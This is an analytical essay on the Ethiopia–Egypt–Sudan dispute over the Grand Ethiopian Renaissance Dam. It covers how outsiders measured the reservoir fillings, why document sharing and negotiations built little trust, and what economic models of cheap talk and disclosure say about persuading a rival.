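A river gauge can detect a change much sooner. Sudan has measured the Blue Nile since the 1960s at El Deim, on the border about 15 kilometres downstream of the dam. It records the flow daily and, in the flood season, the water level hourly.

In July 2020 this gauge recorded the start of Ethiopia's filling of the reservoir. The flow at the border fell suddenly from about 220 million cubic metres a day to 120 million. The river at Khartoum dropped by 0.8 metres in two days, and several large waterworks could not pump for three or four days, which interrupted the supply to millions of people. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, attributed the filling to increased rain, according to Al-Monitor (2020), while Sudan said the dam's gates had been shut. Heavy rain did help the reservoir fill quickly, but rain alone would have raised the flow at the border, so Sudan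 was right about the gates.

Radar images from the satellite-data company Ursa Space fit this account. The water behind the dam spread from 9.3 square kilometres on 27 June to 178.7 on 21 July. Over roughly the same weeks, the lake at Roseires shrank by a quarter, though its size also depends on how much water Sudan releases.

Since Sudan raised the Roseires Dam in 2012, water backing up from its reservoir has distorted readings at the El Deim gauge between June and October, when they matter most. In those months Sudan's irrigation ministry estimates the flow from changes at Roseires instead. Egypt also depends on Sudan to operate the gauge and share the readings. Sudan has been at war since 2023, and the fighting has scattered its irrigation staff, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Falling Nile Levels Expose Gaps in Sudan’s Water Management* (2026).

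Egypt controls its own measurements at Aswan, but it takes them weeks after the water leaves Ethiopia's dam, and they cover the whole Nile. By then the White Nile and the Atbara have joined the river, several Sudanese dams have stored or released some of the water, and Sudanese farmers have taken their share. The measurements show how much water Egypt received, but it would be hard to work out from them what Ethiopia did on a given day.

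None of these gauges measures the flow into the Ethiopian reservoir. That water falls as rain inside Ethiopia, and Ali and colleagues did not have free access to recent Ethiopian measurements. They estimated the inflow with a computer model of the highlands that used satellite-based rainfall estimates. They then subtracted the flow at El Deim and the evaporation to calculate how much water the reservoir retained each day.

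With the best rainfall data, the model's typical error was 1.7 bcm when checked against Landsat and 1.52 bcm against Sentinel. That is about 2 per cent of a full reservoir, but more than a third of what Ethiopia stored in the first year. A different rainfall dataset, which had also performed well in simulating the river before the dam existed, produced a typical error of 62 bcm, most of the reservoir's capacity, because small errors in each day's rain accumulate as the model adds up the days.

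Sudan learned to use such methods after the shock of 2020. Its dam managers worried about the moment in each filling when the rising water would spill over the unfinished middle of the Ethiopian wall, which was lower than the sides. The flow into Sudan could then jump from about 100 million cubic metres a day to 500 or 600 million within days. Engineers combined two-week rain forecasts with satellite measurements of the lake, and worked out the height of the wall from technical reports, television footage and photographs on Facebook and WhatsApp. In 2021 and 2022 they predicted the overflow about a week ahead, to within a day or two.

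That impressive result helped Sudan run Roseires safely, but the engineers did not consider it equal to receiving measurements from Ethiopia. Their task was also easier while the wall was unfinished, because water ran over it whenever it reached the top. Now that the wall is complete, the flow depends much more on when an operator decides to open a gate.

### The five fillings

Ethiopia announced in July 2020 that it had reached its first target of 4.9 billion cubic metres (bcm) of water. An outside measurement using Landsat found 3.82 bcm in August. The difference is smaller than the likely error, so it doesn't show that Ethiopia exaggerated.

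The second filling was a better test. In July 2021 Egypt's irrigation minister said Ethiopia had officially notified him that the filling was under way, according to Reuters' *Egypt notified that Ethiopia has resumed filling of giant dam* (2021). Two weeks later, the state-run Ethiopian News Agency reported that the filling was complete, with a volume of 13.5 bcm, the amount in the plan.

The satellites showed much less. Ali and colleagues found that the reservoir had gained 5.8 bcm, for a total of 8.76 bcm, and NASA put the gain at 6 bcm. The error in these measurements is far too small to account for the shortfall, which was mostly due to the height of the wall. To store 13.5 bcm that year, Ethiopia needed the water to reach 595 metres above sea level, but the middle section of the wall stood at only about 575 metres. Ethiopia's water minister was correct that water was flowing over the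 top, and the filling was "complete" in the sense that the unfinished dam could hold no more.

Other estimates for 2021 were lower still. One based on radar images in July put the volume in the reservoir at about 4.12 bcm, less than half of Ali and colleagues' total. Some of the difference could be because the image was taken before the water had finished rising, or because the amount added that summer was confused with the total. Ahram Online's *Myths and facts on the GERD*, an Egyptian opinion article, also cited satellite images but claimed that Ethiopia had added only 3 bcm, and used this to argue that the project was failing. Its figure was about half of the better-documented ones, which suggests that open satellite data don't prevent each side from choosing a convenient number. Still, everyone who looked could tell that Ethiopia had stored far less than 13.5 bcm.

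That summer, Sudan avoided a repeat of the 2020 shortage. The director of the Roseires Dam reported stable daily flows, according to The EastAfrican's *Ethiopia’s filling of GERD gets muted response*, and Ethiopia's minister credited heavy rain for the early finish of the filling.

The third filling, in 2022, was the largest so far, and estimates of it vary more. Landsat images gave a total of 23.1 bcm and Sentinel images about 20 bcm. The rainfall model implied less than 17 bcm, though it had agreed closely with Landsat after the first two fillings. The model's errors had built up over three years, so the images are probably more accurate.

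In September 2023 the fourth filling brought the water to about 625 metres, and by the following March the reservoir reportedly held 42 bcm. Ethiopia began the fifth filling in July 2024. Reports at the time gave the target as 64 bcm at a level of about 640 metres, but by the panel's dimensions the reservoir holds 74 bcm at that level. An Egyptian engineer with the leaked report could have spotted the mismatch without satellite images. The water reached its full level that autumn.

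Pairs of satellites provide a separate check on the total by detecting the slight extra gravitational pull of large masses of water. *Spatially refined satellite gravimetry captures human signatures* found that the region around the dam had gained 75 gigatonnes of water, give or take 19.4, and attributed all of it to the reservoir. A gigatonne of water is one bcm, so this is very close to the design capacity, but the margin of error is wide enough to also fit a reservoir that was only three-quarters full. The figure also comes from a trend over many years, so it can't show how much water Ethiopia added in any one season.

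Gravity measurements indicated that the water in and around the reservoir increased by about 43 bcm from 2019 to 2022, roughly twice the surface gain shown in the images. Some of the difference may be water that seeped from the reservoir into the fractured rock. The amount of seepage is uncertain because rain soaking into the ground in wet years would have the same effect on gravity. Seepage matters to Egypt because the lost water may never rejoin the river.

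### Too much water, then too little

In the autumn of 2025, shortly after Ethiopia inaugurated the dam, floods struck communities along the Nile in Sudan. Egypt blamed sudden, uncoordinated releases from the dam. Ethiopia denied this and argued that the dam had made the flooding less severe.

The two claims can both be true. A reservoir can absorb part of the river's natural peak in August and then, once full, release a surge in late September. The surge may be smaller than the natural flood would have been, but it can still do great damage if people on the banks think the flood season is over.

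The gauge at El Deim can measure how much water left Ethiopia on each day of such a flood. To find out whether the dam made the flood worse, Egypt would also need to know whether the reservoir was falling, and so adding to the flood, or rising and holding part of it back. If Ethiopia released 200 million cubic metres a day more than the river brought in, the full lake would fall by about 11 centimetres a day. Even a good altimeter could detect the change only after three or four days, and a satellite might not pass over in that time.

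With enough measurements, outsiders can work out roughly how the dam affected a flood. It is much harder for them to judge whether Ethiopia ran the dam badly. That depends on whether the operators could have lowered the reservoir earlier, given the forecasts they had and the number of turbines working, and Ethiopia has the records of both.

In July 2026 Sudan had the opposite problem, as the Blue Nile and the main Nile fell sharply. Drinking-water stations stopped working, particularly in Khartoum, and farmland in the north went without its usual flooding. In allAfrica's *Water Expert Urges Binding GERD Agreement After Nile Levels Fall in Sudan* (2026), Khaled El Nour Ali, a water resources expert, linked the fall to reduced flow from the dam. He said the cause of the reduced flow might have been Ethiopia holding water back, weak rains in the highlands, or both. In May, a regional climate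 centre had forecast below-average rain there.

Other experts told Asharq Al-Awsat that the crisis was more complex than the focus on the dam suggested. On 28 July Ethiopia's water minister, Habtamu Itefa, dismissed Egypt's accusations about the dam as "unfounded", according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Rejects Egypt's Latest GERD Accusations, Again Urges Return to Negotiated Framework* (2026).

Satellites could help distinguish between El Nour's two explanations, since a reservoir that rises while the river below it falls must be holding water back. But they would do so only after the taps in Khartoum had run dry. El Nour wanted Ethiopia to give Sudan daily operating data and its short-term and long-term plans, so that Sudan could adjust its own dams in advance. Sudan and Ethiopia, but not Egypt, had already signed an agreement to share information in October 2022. El Nour was asking them to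 strengthen the exchange, which suggests that the agreement had not been enough.

### What remained out of sight

Satellites and distant gauges can't detect some of what Egypt and Sudan would like to know. Engineers watch for the kind of sliding that worried the expert panel by placing instruments in and under a dam to measure water pressure, leakage and small movements. Radar satellites can sometimes detect movement on a dam's surface, but they can't measure the pressure in a crack deep below it. Sudan would have to see Ethiopia's readings to know that pressure.

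The state of the gates and turbines is only partly visible. A clear image can show water pouring down a spillway, but it is harder to tell whether a turbine is running. Between 2 March and 3 April 2022, Landsat images showed the stored volume falling from 8.06 to 5.77 bcm, and Ali and colleagues attributed this to the first turbine, which Ethiopia had announced in February. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the announcement, because the lake would have fallen in the same way if Ethiopia had opened the low outlets.

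Future releases are the hardest to know, because they depend on decisions that Ethiopia may not have made yet. Ali and colleagues had measured the first three fillings about as well as anyone could from outside. Assuming Ethiopia would keep storing around 10 bcm a year, they estimated that it would need at least five more years to fill the reservoir if the river's flow was average, and at least three if the years were wet, but Ethiopia filled it in two.

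## Did opening the documents build trust between Egypt and Ethiopia?

Governments often say they trust each other when they don't, so their conduct is better evidence than their statements. If Ethiopia's documents had reassured Egypt, Egypt would have begun to accept Ethiopian figures for the dam's effects and stopped hinting at force. The two countries would have signed rules for filling and running the dam, and their engineers would now be exchanging data routinely. Signed rules are the least clear of these signs, because countries that trusted each other completely wouldn't need them. But neither side would bother to negotiate rules that it expected the other to ignore.

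By these standards, the documents built very little trust. Egypt and Ethiopia came closest to it in 2015, when they signed a declaration, and in early 2020, when they agreed on parts of the operating rules, but neither advance lasted.

### A thaw, then talk of sabotage

Relations improved in 2011, before Ethiopia had disclosed anything. That February, Egyptians overthrew Hosni Mubarak, their president of almost thirty years, and the new government wanted to mend relations with the upstream countries. Sharaf went to Ethiopia in May, and Meles put off ratifying the Cooperative Framework Agreement. Ethiopia didn't give the expert panel its documents until the next year, so reading them can't have caused the improvement, and it's more likely that better relations led to the offer to share them.

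It also depended on leaders who soon left office. Meles died in August 2012, while the panel was still working, and Hailemariam Desalegn succeeded him. In Egypt, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood had become president that June.

On 3 June 2013, three days after the panel delivered its report, Morsi met Egyptian party leaders to discuss the dam. State television broadcast the meeting live, apparently without most of the guests knowing. The head of an ultraconservative Islamist party suggested supporting rebels inside Ethiopia and, if that failed, having Egypt's intelligence service destroy the dam. Another politician proposed spreading a rumour that Egypt was acquiring refuelling aircraft, so that Ethiopia would fear an air strike. Morsi said Egypt would not commit any aggression, and an aide later apologised for not warning the guests about the cameras. But a week later Morsi said in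 a speech that "all options" were open. On 13 June Ethiopia's parliament ratified the treaty that Meles had held back as a courtesy to Egypt.

Ethiopia later complained to the Security Council, in Amde's letter, that "bellicose statements" by senior Egyptian officials had delayed further talks by five months. The meeting was a response to more than the panel's findings, though. Ethiopia had diverted the Blue Nile on 28 May, and many Egyptians saw the ceremony as proof that it would not wait for the experts. Morsi was also facing mass protests, which gave him his own reasons to unite his opponents around a foreign quarrel, and the army removed him on 3 July. Still, if a year with Ethiopia's documents had reassured Egypt's two experts, they had not managed to reassure Egypt's politicians.

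Talks resumed in November 2013, for the first time since the panel's review, and broke down in Khartoum in January 2014 when Egypt walked out. The dispute was over who would oversee the two joint studies that the panel had recommended. The three countries wanted a committee to do it, but Egypt insisted that foreign experts sit alongside the committee, while Ethiopia wanted only members from the three countries.

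Relations improved again that summer. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi became Egypt's president in June 2014, and less than three weeks later he and Hailemariam issued a joint statement in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. By August the committee was in place, with four experts from each country and none from elsewhere. Egypt had dropped its condition, though neither government has mentioned Egypt receiving any important new documents. The change of president seems to have helped the talks more than the panel's 800 pages did.

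### A declaration with the hard part left blank

The best evidence that the panel's work built some confidence is in the Declaration of Principles, which Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed in Khartoum on 23 March 2015. In Principle VIII, the three countries "appreciate the efforts undertaken thus far by Ethiopia" to carry out the panel's safety recommendations, and Ethiopia promises to continue. The design documents were also more useful for judging safety than for any other subject.

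The three leaders put off agreeing on rules for running the dam. Principle V gave them fifteen months from the start of the joint studies to "agree on guidelines and rules", and called for a mechanism to coordinate the dam with the reservoirs downstream. In Principle VII, they promised to share only the data "needed for the conduct of the TNC joint studies" (the TNC was the new committee). If the studies failed, the countries would have no agreed basis for the rules and no remaining promise of data.

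Principle VI, titled "Principle of Confidence Building", provides only that the downstream countries will have priority in buying the dam's electricity. Trade can give neighbours a reason to get along, but Egypt would not have learned from a power contract how much water was coming.

The leaders also left open whether Ethiopia could start filling the reservoir before they had agreed on the rules. They were to agree on rules for the first filling "in parallel with the construction". Egypt concluded that construction could continue during the studies but that filling had to wait for the rules. Ethiopia answered that filling was part of construction, because the engineers had always planned to fill the reservoir while they built the wall. Egypt's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since rules for a filling are of little use once it is over. But the text doesn't explicitly require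 Ethiopia to wait, and Egypt could have insisted that it did.

To defend its reading, Ethiopia used the disclosed documents against Egypt. In a memorandum to the Security Council, the Government of Ethiopia (2020) said it had submitted more than 150 documents explaining this design to the two downstream countries in 2012. By Ethiopia's account, Egypt therefore knew about the overlap when it signed. Ethiopia made a similar argument about the reservoir's size. Amde's letter accuses Egypt of "backtracking" because the panel, which had Egyptian members, had found the size consistent with the river's flow. Egypt's experts had gone to examine the dam, and Ethiopia later presented what they read and signed as a kind of consent.

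### Why the joint studies stalled

The three countries finally hired a French consultancy, BRLi, in September 2016 to finish both studies in eleven months. Ethiopia blamed part of the delay on Egypt, which wanted its own choice of firm as a subcontractor. That firm withdrew, and Egypt asked for another. BRLi then wrote an inception report, which set out its planned methods, but it never got much further with the studies.

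One dispute was about how far downstream the studies should extend. In Edrees's letter, Egypt says that Ethiopia objected to studying the Nile Delta, where much of Egypt's farmland lies. The panel had recommended that the study area "extend down to the Nile Delta", so if Egypt's account is accurate, Ethiopia opposed advice that its own two experts had signed.

The harder dispute was about the baseline, the conditions without the dam against which the consultants would measure its effects. Egypt wanted them to use the river as it was, including the water Egypt already took. Ethiopia replied that this would tacitly accept the 1959 division of the river, which it had never agreed to.

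To see why the choice mattered, suppose that in a dry year the dam cut Egypt's supply from 55 bcm to 50 (these figures are invented). Egypt would have lost 5 bcm compared with what it uses now, but nothing compared with a division of the river that entitled it to only 48 bcm. The choice could also cost Ethiopia money, because under Principle III a country that causes significant harm must try to remedy it and, where appropriate, discuss compensation.

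The consultants could in theory have reported the physical change and left the diplomats to settle who was entitled to what. Environmental studies normally start from present conditions, so Egypt's request was not unusual in itself. But Ethiopia had good reason to think that Egypt would use the resulting number to measure what Ethiopia owed it.

In 2018 the correspondence broke down. Egypt says that in May ministers and intelligence chiefs from the three countries agreed to send the consultants their comments and drafted a covering email, but that Ethiopia, which then chaired the committee, refused to send it. Ethiopia says that Egypt blocked the comments for more than two years. Egypt's account has more checkable detail, but both governments were arguing their own case. Ethiopia also accused Egypt of withholding data that the studies needed, which, if true, broke the declaration's only promise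 about data.

In December 2017, fifteen months after the countries hired BRLi, Ethiopia sent Egypt and Sudan its own plan to fill the reservoir in five or six years. A group of fifteen scientists, five from each country, then tried to work out filling scenarios without the consultants. Egypt and Ethiopia each say they proposed the group. Ethiopia says the water ministers reached a consensus on the group's findings in September 2018, but Egypt declined at the last minute to sign the record. Egypt says the discussions showed that the gap between the countries was growing.

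In August 2019 Egypt made a proposal that, according to Ethiopia, called for a guaranteed yearly release, a minimum water level behind the High Aswan Dam, and an office at the Ethiopian dam "for joint management". Egypt had once had resident staff at Owen Falls. To Ethiopia, the request for an office looked like a foreign power asking for a share of control. Egypt might have had more success if it had asked only to read the gauges, though Ethiopia later objected to monitoring as well.

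### The talks in Washington

Egypt asked for outside help, and from November 2019 the United States and the World Bank took part in the negotiations. Ethiopia accepted them as observers, while Egypt called them mediators. Over four months the ministers met ten times, and their lawyers and engineers held two more meetings. Egypt judged that the talks had achieved more in those months than in the previous five years.

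By Egypt's account, the three countries agreed to fill the reservoir in stages, which would take five years if the river's flow was average or better. In normal years afterwards, Ethiopia would keep the water at about 625 metres above sea level and release as much as flowed in. A technical committee and a committee of ministers would "monitor and verify" that the countries kept to the agreement and ensure that they exchanged data. This would have given Egypt a form of monitoring, but the agreement did not come into force.

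Ethiopia's letters partly confirm this. In June 2020, Ethiopia wrote that it had agreed to a coordination mechanism and to reciprocal exchange of data, but in the same paragraph it accused Egypt of seeking to monitor the dam in "blatant disregard" of Ethiopia's sovereign rights. The two governments may never have meant the same thing by the committee they had supposedly agreed on.

The talks broke down over droughts. On 30 January 2020 the Americans proposed specific volumes of water for Ethiopia to release in dry years. Egypt says that all three delegations accepted the text at first and that Ethiopia reversed itself that evening and the next morning. Ethiopia also rejected binding arbitration as the last step in settling disputes, and a clause on future projects further up the Blue Nile.

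Ethiopia's objection to fixed releases concerned more than the dam. If it promised to release 35 billion cubic metres a year, for instance, every canal it later dug upstream would make that promise harder to keep. A rule about the dam could therefore limit how much water Ethiopia used anywhere on the river. Egypt and Sudan had agreed to such limits for themselves in 1959. Ethiopia said it would accept fixed figures only temporarily and that a permanent division would have to include all the Nile countries. Egypt's difficulty was just as real, because a promise to release water means little if Ethiopia can use the water before it reaches the dam.

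Ethiopia did offer one drought rule, which would postpone the second phase of the filling if less than 31 bcm flowed into the reservoir that year. According to the memorandum to the Security Council, the Blue Nile's flow fell below that level in 1913, 1972 and 1984. So the concession would have protected Egypt in some of the worst years on record but would rarely have applied. Egypt would also have had to trust Ethiopia's inflow figures or estimate the inflow from rainfall.

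Ethiopia asked to postpone the last meeting, scheduled for the end of February 2020. The others met without it, and on 28 February Egypt initialled a text that the United States had prepared with the World Bank's help. Ethiopia rejected the text, and Sudan did not initial it. Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026) reports that Egypt's irrigation minister, Hani Sewilam, said in October 2026 that all three countries had approved the draft. His account is contradicted by Egypt's own 2020 letter, which lists the parts that Ethiopia had refused.

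### Rival letters to the Security Council

In April 2020 Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister since 2018, proposed an agreement covering only the first two years of filling. Egypt and Sudan refused because this would have let the filling start while the rules for droughts and later operation were still unsettled. Egypt then wrote to the Security Council on 1 May, and Ethiopia replied on 14 May.

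Ethiopia listed the panel first among its steps to "ensure transparency and build confidence". It wrote that it had invited Egypt and Sudan to evaluate the design "in an unprecedented manner" and that the panel had found the dam up to international standards. Egypt called the same panel's findings "deeply troubling". Each government chose the parts of the report that suited it. Ethiopia also claimed that the panel's recommendation of two further studies was not due to any negative evaluation. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's description of the hydrological study as "very basic".

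Egypt and Ethiopia disagreed even about which documents Ethiopia had shared. Egypt complained that Ethiopia hadn't shared its plan for the first two years. Ethiopia wrote that it had shared its staged plan with both neighbours, and that the plan came from undisputed sections of the Washington rules. They may have meant different documents. Still, after nine years of technical meetings, neither government accepted the other's account of whether Ethiopia had shared a plan.

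In June, Egypt again asked the Council to intervene, and Ethiopia replied that the dam did not threaten anyone's peace. In July, Ethiopia began filling the reservoir without an agreement.

### An offer of data

By spring 2021 Ethiopia was preparing for a second, larger filling of the reservoir. On 30 March Sisi warned that no one could take a drop of Egypt's water and that the region would become unimaginably unstable if anyone tried. African Union talks in Kinshasa failed a few days later.

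On 10 April Ethiopia's water minister, Seleshi Bekele, invited his Egyptian and Sudanese counterparts in a letter to name dam operators who would exchange data with Ethiopia before and during the filling (Ethiopian Embassy, *Ethiopia invites Sudan and Egypt to nominate dam operators for data exchange*, 2021). Al-Monitor (2021) reported that he called the exchange a good opportunity to build trust and gave notice that Ethiopia would test the dam's lower gates by releasing up to 1 billion cubic metres of water.

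Egypt and Sudan rejected Ethiopia's offer to share data the same day. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan declines Ethiopian proposal for data sharing on GERD filling* (2021) reported that both wanted a legally binding agreement first. Egypt Today's *Egypt rejects Ethiopian invitation to nominate operators for data exchange* (2021) noted that Ethiopia intended to fill the reservoir in July even though the three countries had not reached an agreement. Ethiopia would accept only general guidelines, according to The Media Line.

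The refusal seems puzzling, particularly Sudan's, because its waterworks had stopped pumping the previous summer when the river dropped without warning. Daily figures from Ethiopia would have helped Sudan's engineers. The figures would also have been easier to check than the blueprints, since the engineers could have compared them with their own gauge at the border and caught a false figure for the flow within a day or so.

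But the downstream governments had reason to be careful about what they accepted. Ethiopia had already cited the 2012 documents as evidence that Egypt knew what it was signing. If Egypt named an operator for the second filling, Ethiopia could say that Egypt had taken part in it. The three countries might have avoided this with a sentence stating that the exchange did not affect anyone's legal position. Instead, Egypt wrote to the Security Council again three days later, and Ethiopia sent a letter on 16 April accusing Egypt and Sudan of not negotiating in good faith, according to the Ethiopian Embassy's *Ethiopia Calls On Security Council To Urge Egypt And Sudan To Return* (2021).

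Sudan eventually signed the information-sharing agreement of October 2022 without the binding treaty it had demanded. It is so close to the dam that the next day's water release matters more to it than the legal dispute. Egypt could keep holding out for a treaty because the High Aswan Dam buffers it against short-term changes in the river's flow, and it never made a similar arrangement.

### Where the dispute stands

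Sisi and Abiy tried again in July 2023, promising to finish an agreement within four months. When negotiators met in August, they still had not settled how much water Ethiopia would release in a multiyear drought or how the countries would resolve future disputes, according to *Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan resume negotiations over a disputed dam*. The talks ended in December without an agreement, and Ethiopia later finished the dam.

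Diplomacy continued in the autumn of 2026 but produced no agreement. The National's *Egypt committed to diplomatic solution on Nile dam dispute with Ethiopia* (2026) reported that Egypt's prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, said on 4 October that his country was committed to a diplomatic solution. A few days later, Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026) reported that the United States was offering to mediate again. Yet later that month Sewilam said that Egypt had exhausted every path of negotiation.

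At the end of November, Egypt disclosed that Somalia had also tried to mediate. Somalia's proposal reportedly included commercial access for landlocked Ethiopia to a port on the Indian Ocean. Egypt's foreign minister said Ethiopia had rejected it, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026). If this description is right, Somalia was trying to broaden the negotiations after seeing that arguments about water alone had made no progress.

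The two governments now praise information sharing in similar words but mean different things by it. On 25 October Sisi called prior notification, the exchange of studies and consultation practical tools for building trust. The next day Ethiopia's water ministry called for "reliable information-sharing", according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026). Sisi was asking for a say before a neighbour builds, while Ethiopia wants to cooperate with its neighbours without needing their permission. In the same speech, Sisi warned that anyone expecting Egypt to accept a fait accompli was making "a losing wager", as Xinhua's *Egypt's water security cannot be compromised* (2026) reported.

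Egypt also objects to Ethiopia's plans for further projects on the Blue Nile, which allAfrica named as a cause of rising tension in 2026. The clause that Ethiopia rejected in Washington was about such projects.

Egypt's complaint doesn't seem to rest on water it has already lost. On 20 September, a headline published alongside Al-Shorouk's *مصر لن تسمح بتكرار فرض أمر واقع جديد على النيل الشرقي* (2026) attributed to Sewilam the remark that Egypt's share had not been affected. A headline is weak evidence, and he may have meant that Egypt's own measures had protected the supply. If he did say it, Egypt mainly distrusts what Ethiopia might do in a future drought.

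### Would the documents have worked in a better setting?

Egypt stayed suspicious after Ethiopia opened its documents, but this doesn't show that disclosure can't build trust, because Ethiopia disclosed them in about the worst conditions for persuading anyone. Construction had begun, so Egypt could comment on the dam but not on whether to build it. Egyptian experts had also seen a more modest plan. In 2007, according to Ethiopia's own letter, an Egyptian had led a joint preliminary study of a dam at the site. That study recommended a reservoir about a fifth the size of the one Ethiopia later planned in secret. The secrecy gave Egyptian officials reason to doubt that the next set of drawings would be complete.

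Egypt has offered a comparison that seems to show that earlier disclosure can help secure agreement. allAfrica's *Egypt Says It Backs South Sudan's Fula Dam After Review* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Sewilam said Egypt had agreed to the planned dam on the White Nile, where construction has not begun, after reviewing the studies, exchanging information and joining consultations. He cited the project as an example of how to build on a shared river and Ethiopia's dam as an example of the opposite.

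The comparison is weaker than Sewilam made it sound. Egypt's review found that the Fula Dam's impact would be minor and manageable, according to CairoScene's *South Sudan Dam Approved After Review Finds Limited Nile Impact* (2026), so Egypt risked little by trusting its neighbour. Sewilam also had a diplomatic interest in showing that Egypt approves dams when other countries consult it, and South Sudan's dams minister had said that his country would go ahead whatever the downstream countries thought. The Fula case shows that Egypt will accept a dam after reviewing documents about it, but not that it would have accepted a 74 bcm reservoir on the Blue Nile if Ethiopia had sent the same kind of documents in 2009.

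Even a perfect set of documents would probably have failed because the parties disagreed over who owned the river. The joint studies failed when the parties had to define what counted as Egypt's water, and the Washington talks failed partly for the same reason. With better hydrology, the parties would have known how much a given release reduced the supply at Aswan, but they would still have had to settle whether Egypt was entitled to the lost water.

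Ethiopia has a fair case that it was more open than its critics admit and got little in return. Egypt built the High Aswan Dam without consulting it and, according to Ethiopia, ignored its protests over Egyptian water projects in 1956, 1957, 1980 and 1997. Ethiopia also says Egypt refused to share data on its own reservoir's level and releases. If it did, Egypt has little ground to complain about Ethiopian secrecy. Without those figures, it is harder for Ethiopia to judge how badly a dry year would hurt Egypt. Still, calling Ethiopia's openness "unprecedented" goes too far. Egypt had approved the plans for the Owen Falls dam sixty years earlier, although Britain negotiated for Uganda, and Ethiopia withheld some of what the panel requested.

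Egypt argues that information without binding rules gives it no assurance, because even if it knew everything about the dam, it could still lose water if Ethiopia changed its mind. This argument is correct but incomplete, and the clause letting Ethiopia adjust the yearly rules strengthens it. But Egypt would have needed data under any treaty to tell whether anyone was following the rules. By refusing the 2021 offer, it gave up a chance to learn, before signing anything, whether Ethiopia was reporting its figures honestly.

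### What the disclosure did achieve

The clearest gains were in safety. If the contractor lengthened the emergency spillway in response to the panel, as reported, people in Sudan are safer because Ethiopia let outsiders read the design. The thanks in Principle VIII suggest that Ethiopia acted on other advice too, though the declaration doesn't list the changes. In its May 2020 letter, Ethiopia wrote only that it was carrying out the recommendations "at different levels of design and construction". That doesn't show what the engineers did about the panel's warning on sliding.

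The panel also gave the three governments a common list of what they didn't know. It recommended two joint studies to all three, and they built their 2015 declaration around those studies. That made later arguments more precise. In 2011 Egypt was asking whether the dam would reduce its quota at all. By the 2020 talks in Washington, negotiators were arguing about volumes of water for defined kinds of drought. Some of this progress would have happened anyway as the dam went up and Egypt lost hope of preventing it. But one of the panel's open questions, how Ethiopia would run the dam, was still unsettled in October 2026, when the two countries had no agreement on managing droughts, sharing data or coordinating releases.

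## When do documents that cannot be checked persuade a rival?

Egypt read Ethiopia's documents and stayed suspicious. Some of its reasons were specific to the Nile, such as the dispute over the 1959 water shares. But in the early 1980s economists worked out why a reader might be right to discount what an interested party writes, and when that would be a mistake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into two families, one assuming that people can withhold information but can't lie, and the other that they can say whatever they like.

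### When talk is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver whose action in response affects them both. The sender gives up nothing by sending the message. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) also specifies that nobody can punish the sender afterwards for lying, and that the sender can't bind itself in advance to tell the truth. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

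If the two sides want exactly opposite things, cheap talk (claims the receiver cannot check) cannot persuade the receiver, because any response that helped the sender would hurt the receiver. If they want nearly the same thing, a message can be informative as long as it is vague.

An invented example shows why vagueness helps. Suppose a dam's owner knows how much water its neighbour will lack next year, while the neighbour knows only that the shortfall is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10 billion cubic metres (bcm). The neighbour wants to cut its planting to match the true shortfall. The owner also wants the neighbour to prepare, but to plan for 1 bcm too little, to avoid a fuss. If the neighbour believed exact figures, an owner who foresaw a shortfall of 6 bcm would announce 5. The neighbour would learn to add 1, the owner would subtract a little more, and soon the neighbour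 could learn nothing from the figures.

The neighbour can still believe a rough statement. If the owner says only whether the shortfall is above or below 7 bcm, the neighbour can plan for the middle of the range it hears, which is 8.5 or 3.5. An owner who foresees a shortfall of 8 would like the neighbour to plan for 7. It tells the truth because the neighbour then plans for 8.5, which is only 1.5 too high for the owner, whereas a lie would lead to a plan for 3.5, which is 3.5 too low. The dividing line has to be at 7 because an owner who foresees a shortfall of exactly 7 would like a plan for 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5. If the owner wanted to understate the shortfall by 2.5 bcm or more, no dividing line would work, and the neighbour could ignore what the owner said.

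Sobel and Crawford proved the general version. The sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. The more alike the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver gains from the most informative arrangement. (Kono and Kandori's 2021 *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* repaired part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.) Even between friends, a worse outcome is always possible, in which the receiver expects nonsense and doesn't listen, so the sender has no reason to be careful.

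This fits the Nile fairly well. Ethiopia and its neighbours all want the dam to stand, so Ethiopia has little to gain by misleading them about the foundations, and the 2015 declaration thanks Ethiopia for its work on safety. Their interests conflict over who gets less water in a drought, which the three countries did not settle.

The model doesn't fit perfectly, because engineering documents take some effort to fake. A government can claim in one sentence that a dam will cause no harm, but faking 150 studies whose levels, volumes and flows agree with one another is a great deal of work, and a foreign engineer may still find a mistake. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so a lie can hurt them later. For both reasons, documents are better evidence than the pure model implies, though mostly on matters that an engineer can calculate.

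### When silence looks bad

The result is very different if a seller can keep quiet but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. A buyer can count the apples after the sale, so a false label would be pointless. But the seller may leave the box unlabelled or write "at least" some number.

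Suppose the label promises at least six apples. If there were seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty, since a seller with any apples would have mentioned them. The seller can foresee this and gains nothing by being vague, so it discloses the true number, even with no competitors and no law requiring it to.

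Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Suspicion alone gets everything disclosed only under several conditions. Someone must be able to prove a false statement false easily, and the buyer must know that the seller has the information. The buyer must also be able to tell when the seller is withholding something, which Milgrom admitted is an extreme assumption. Disclosure must have no drawbacks of its own, so that bad news is the seller's only reason for silence. If these conditions held between governments, suspicion would bring out every document and inspection would hardly matter.

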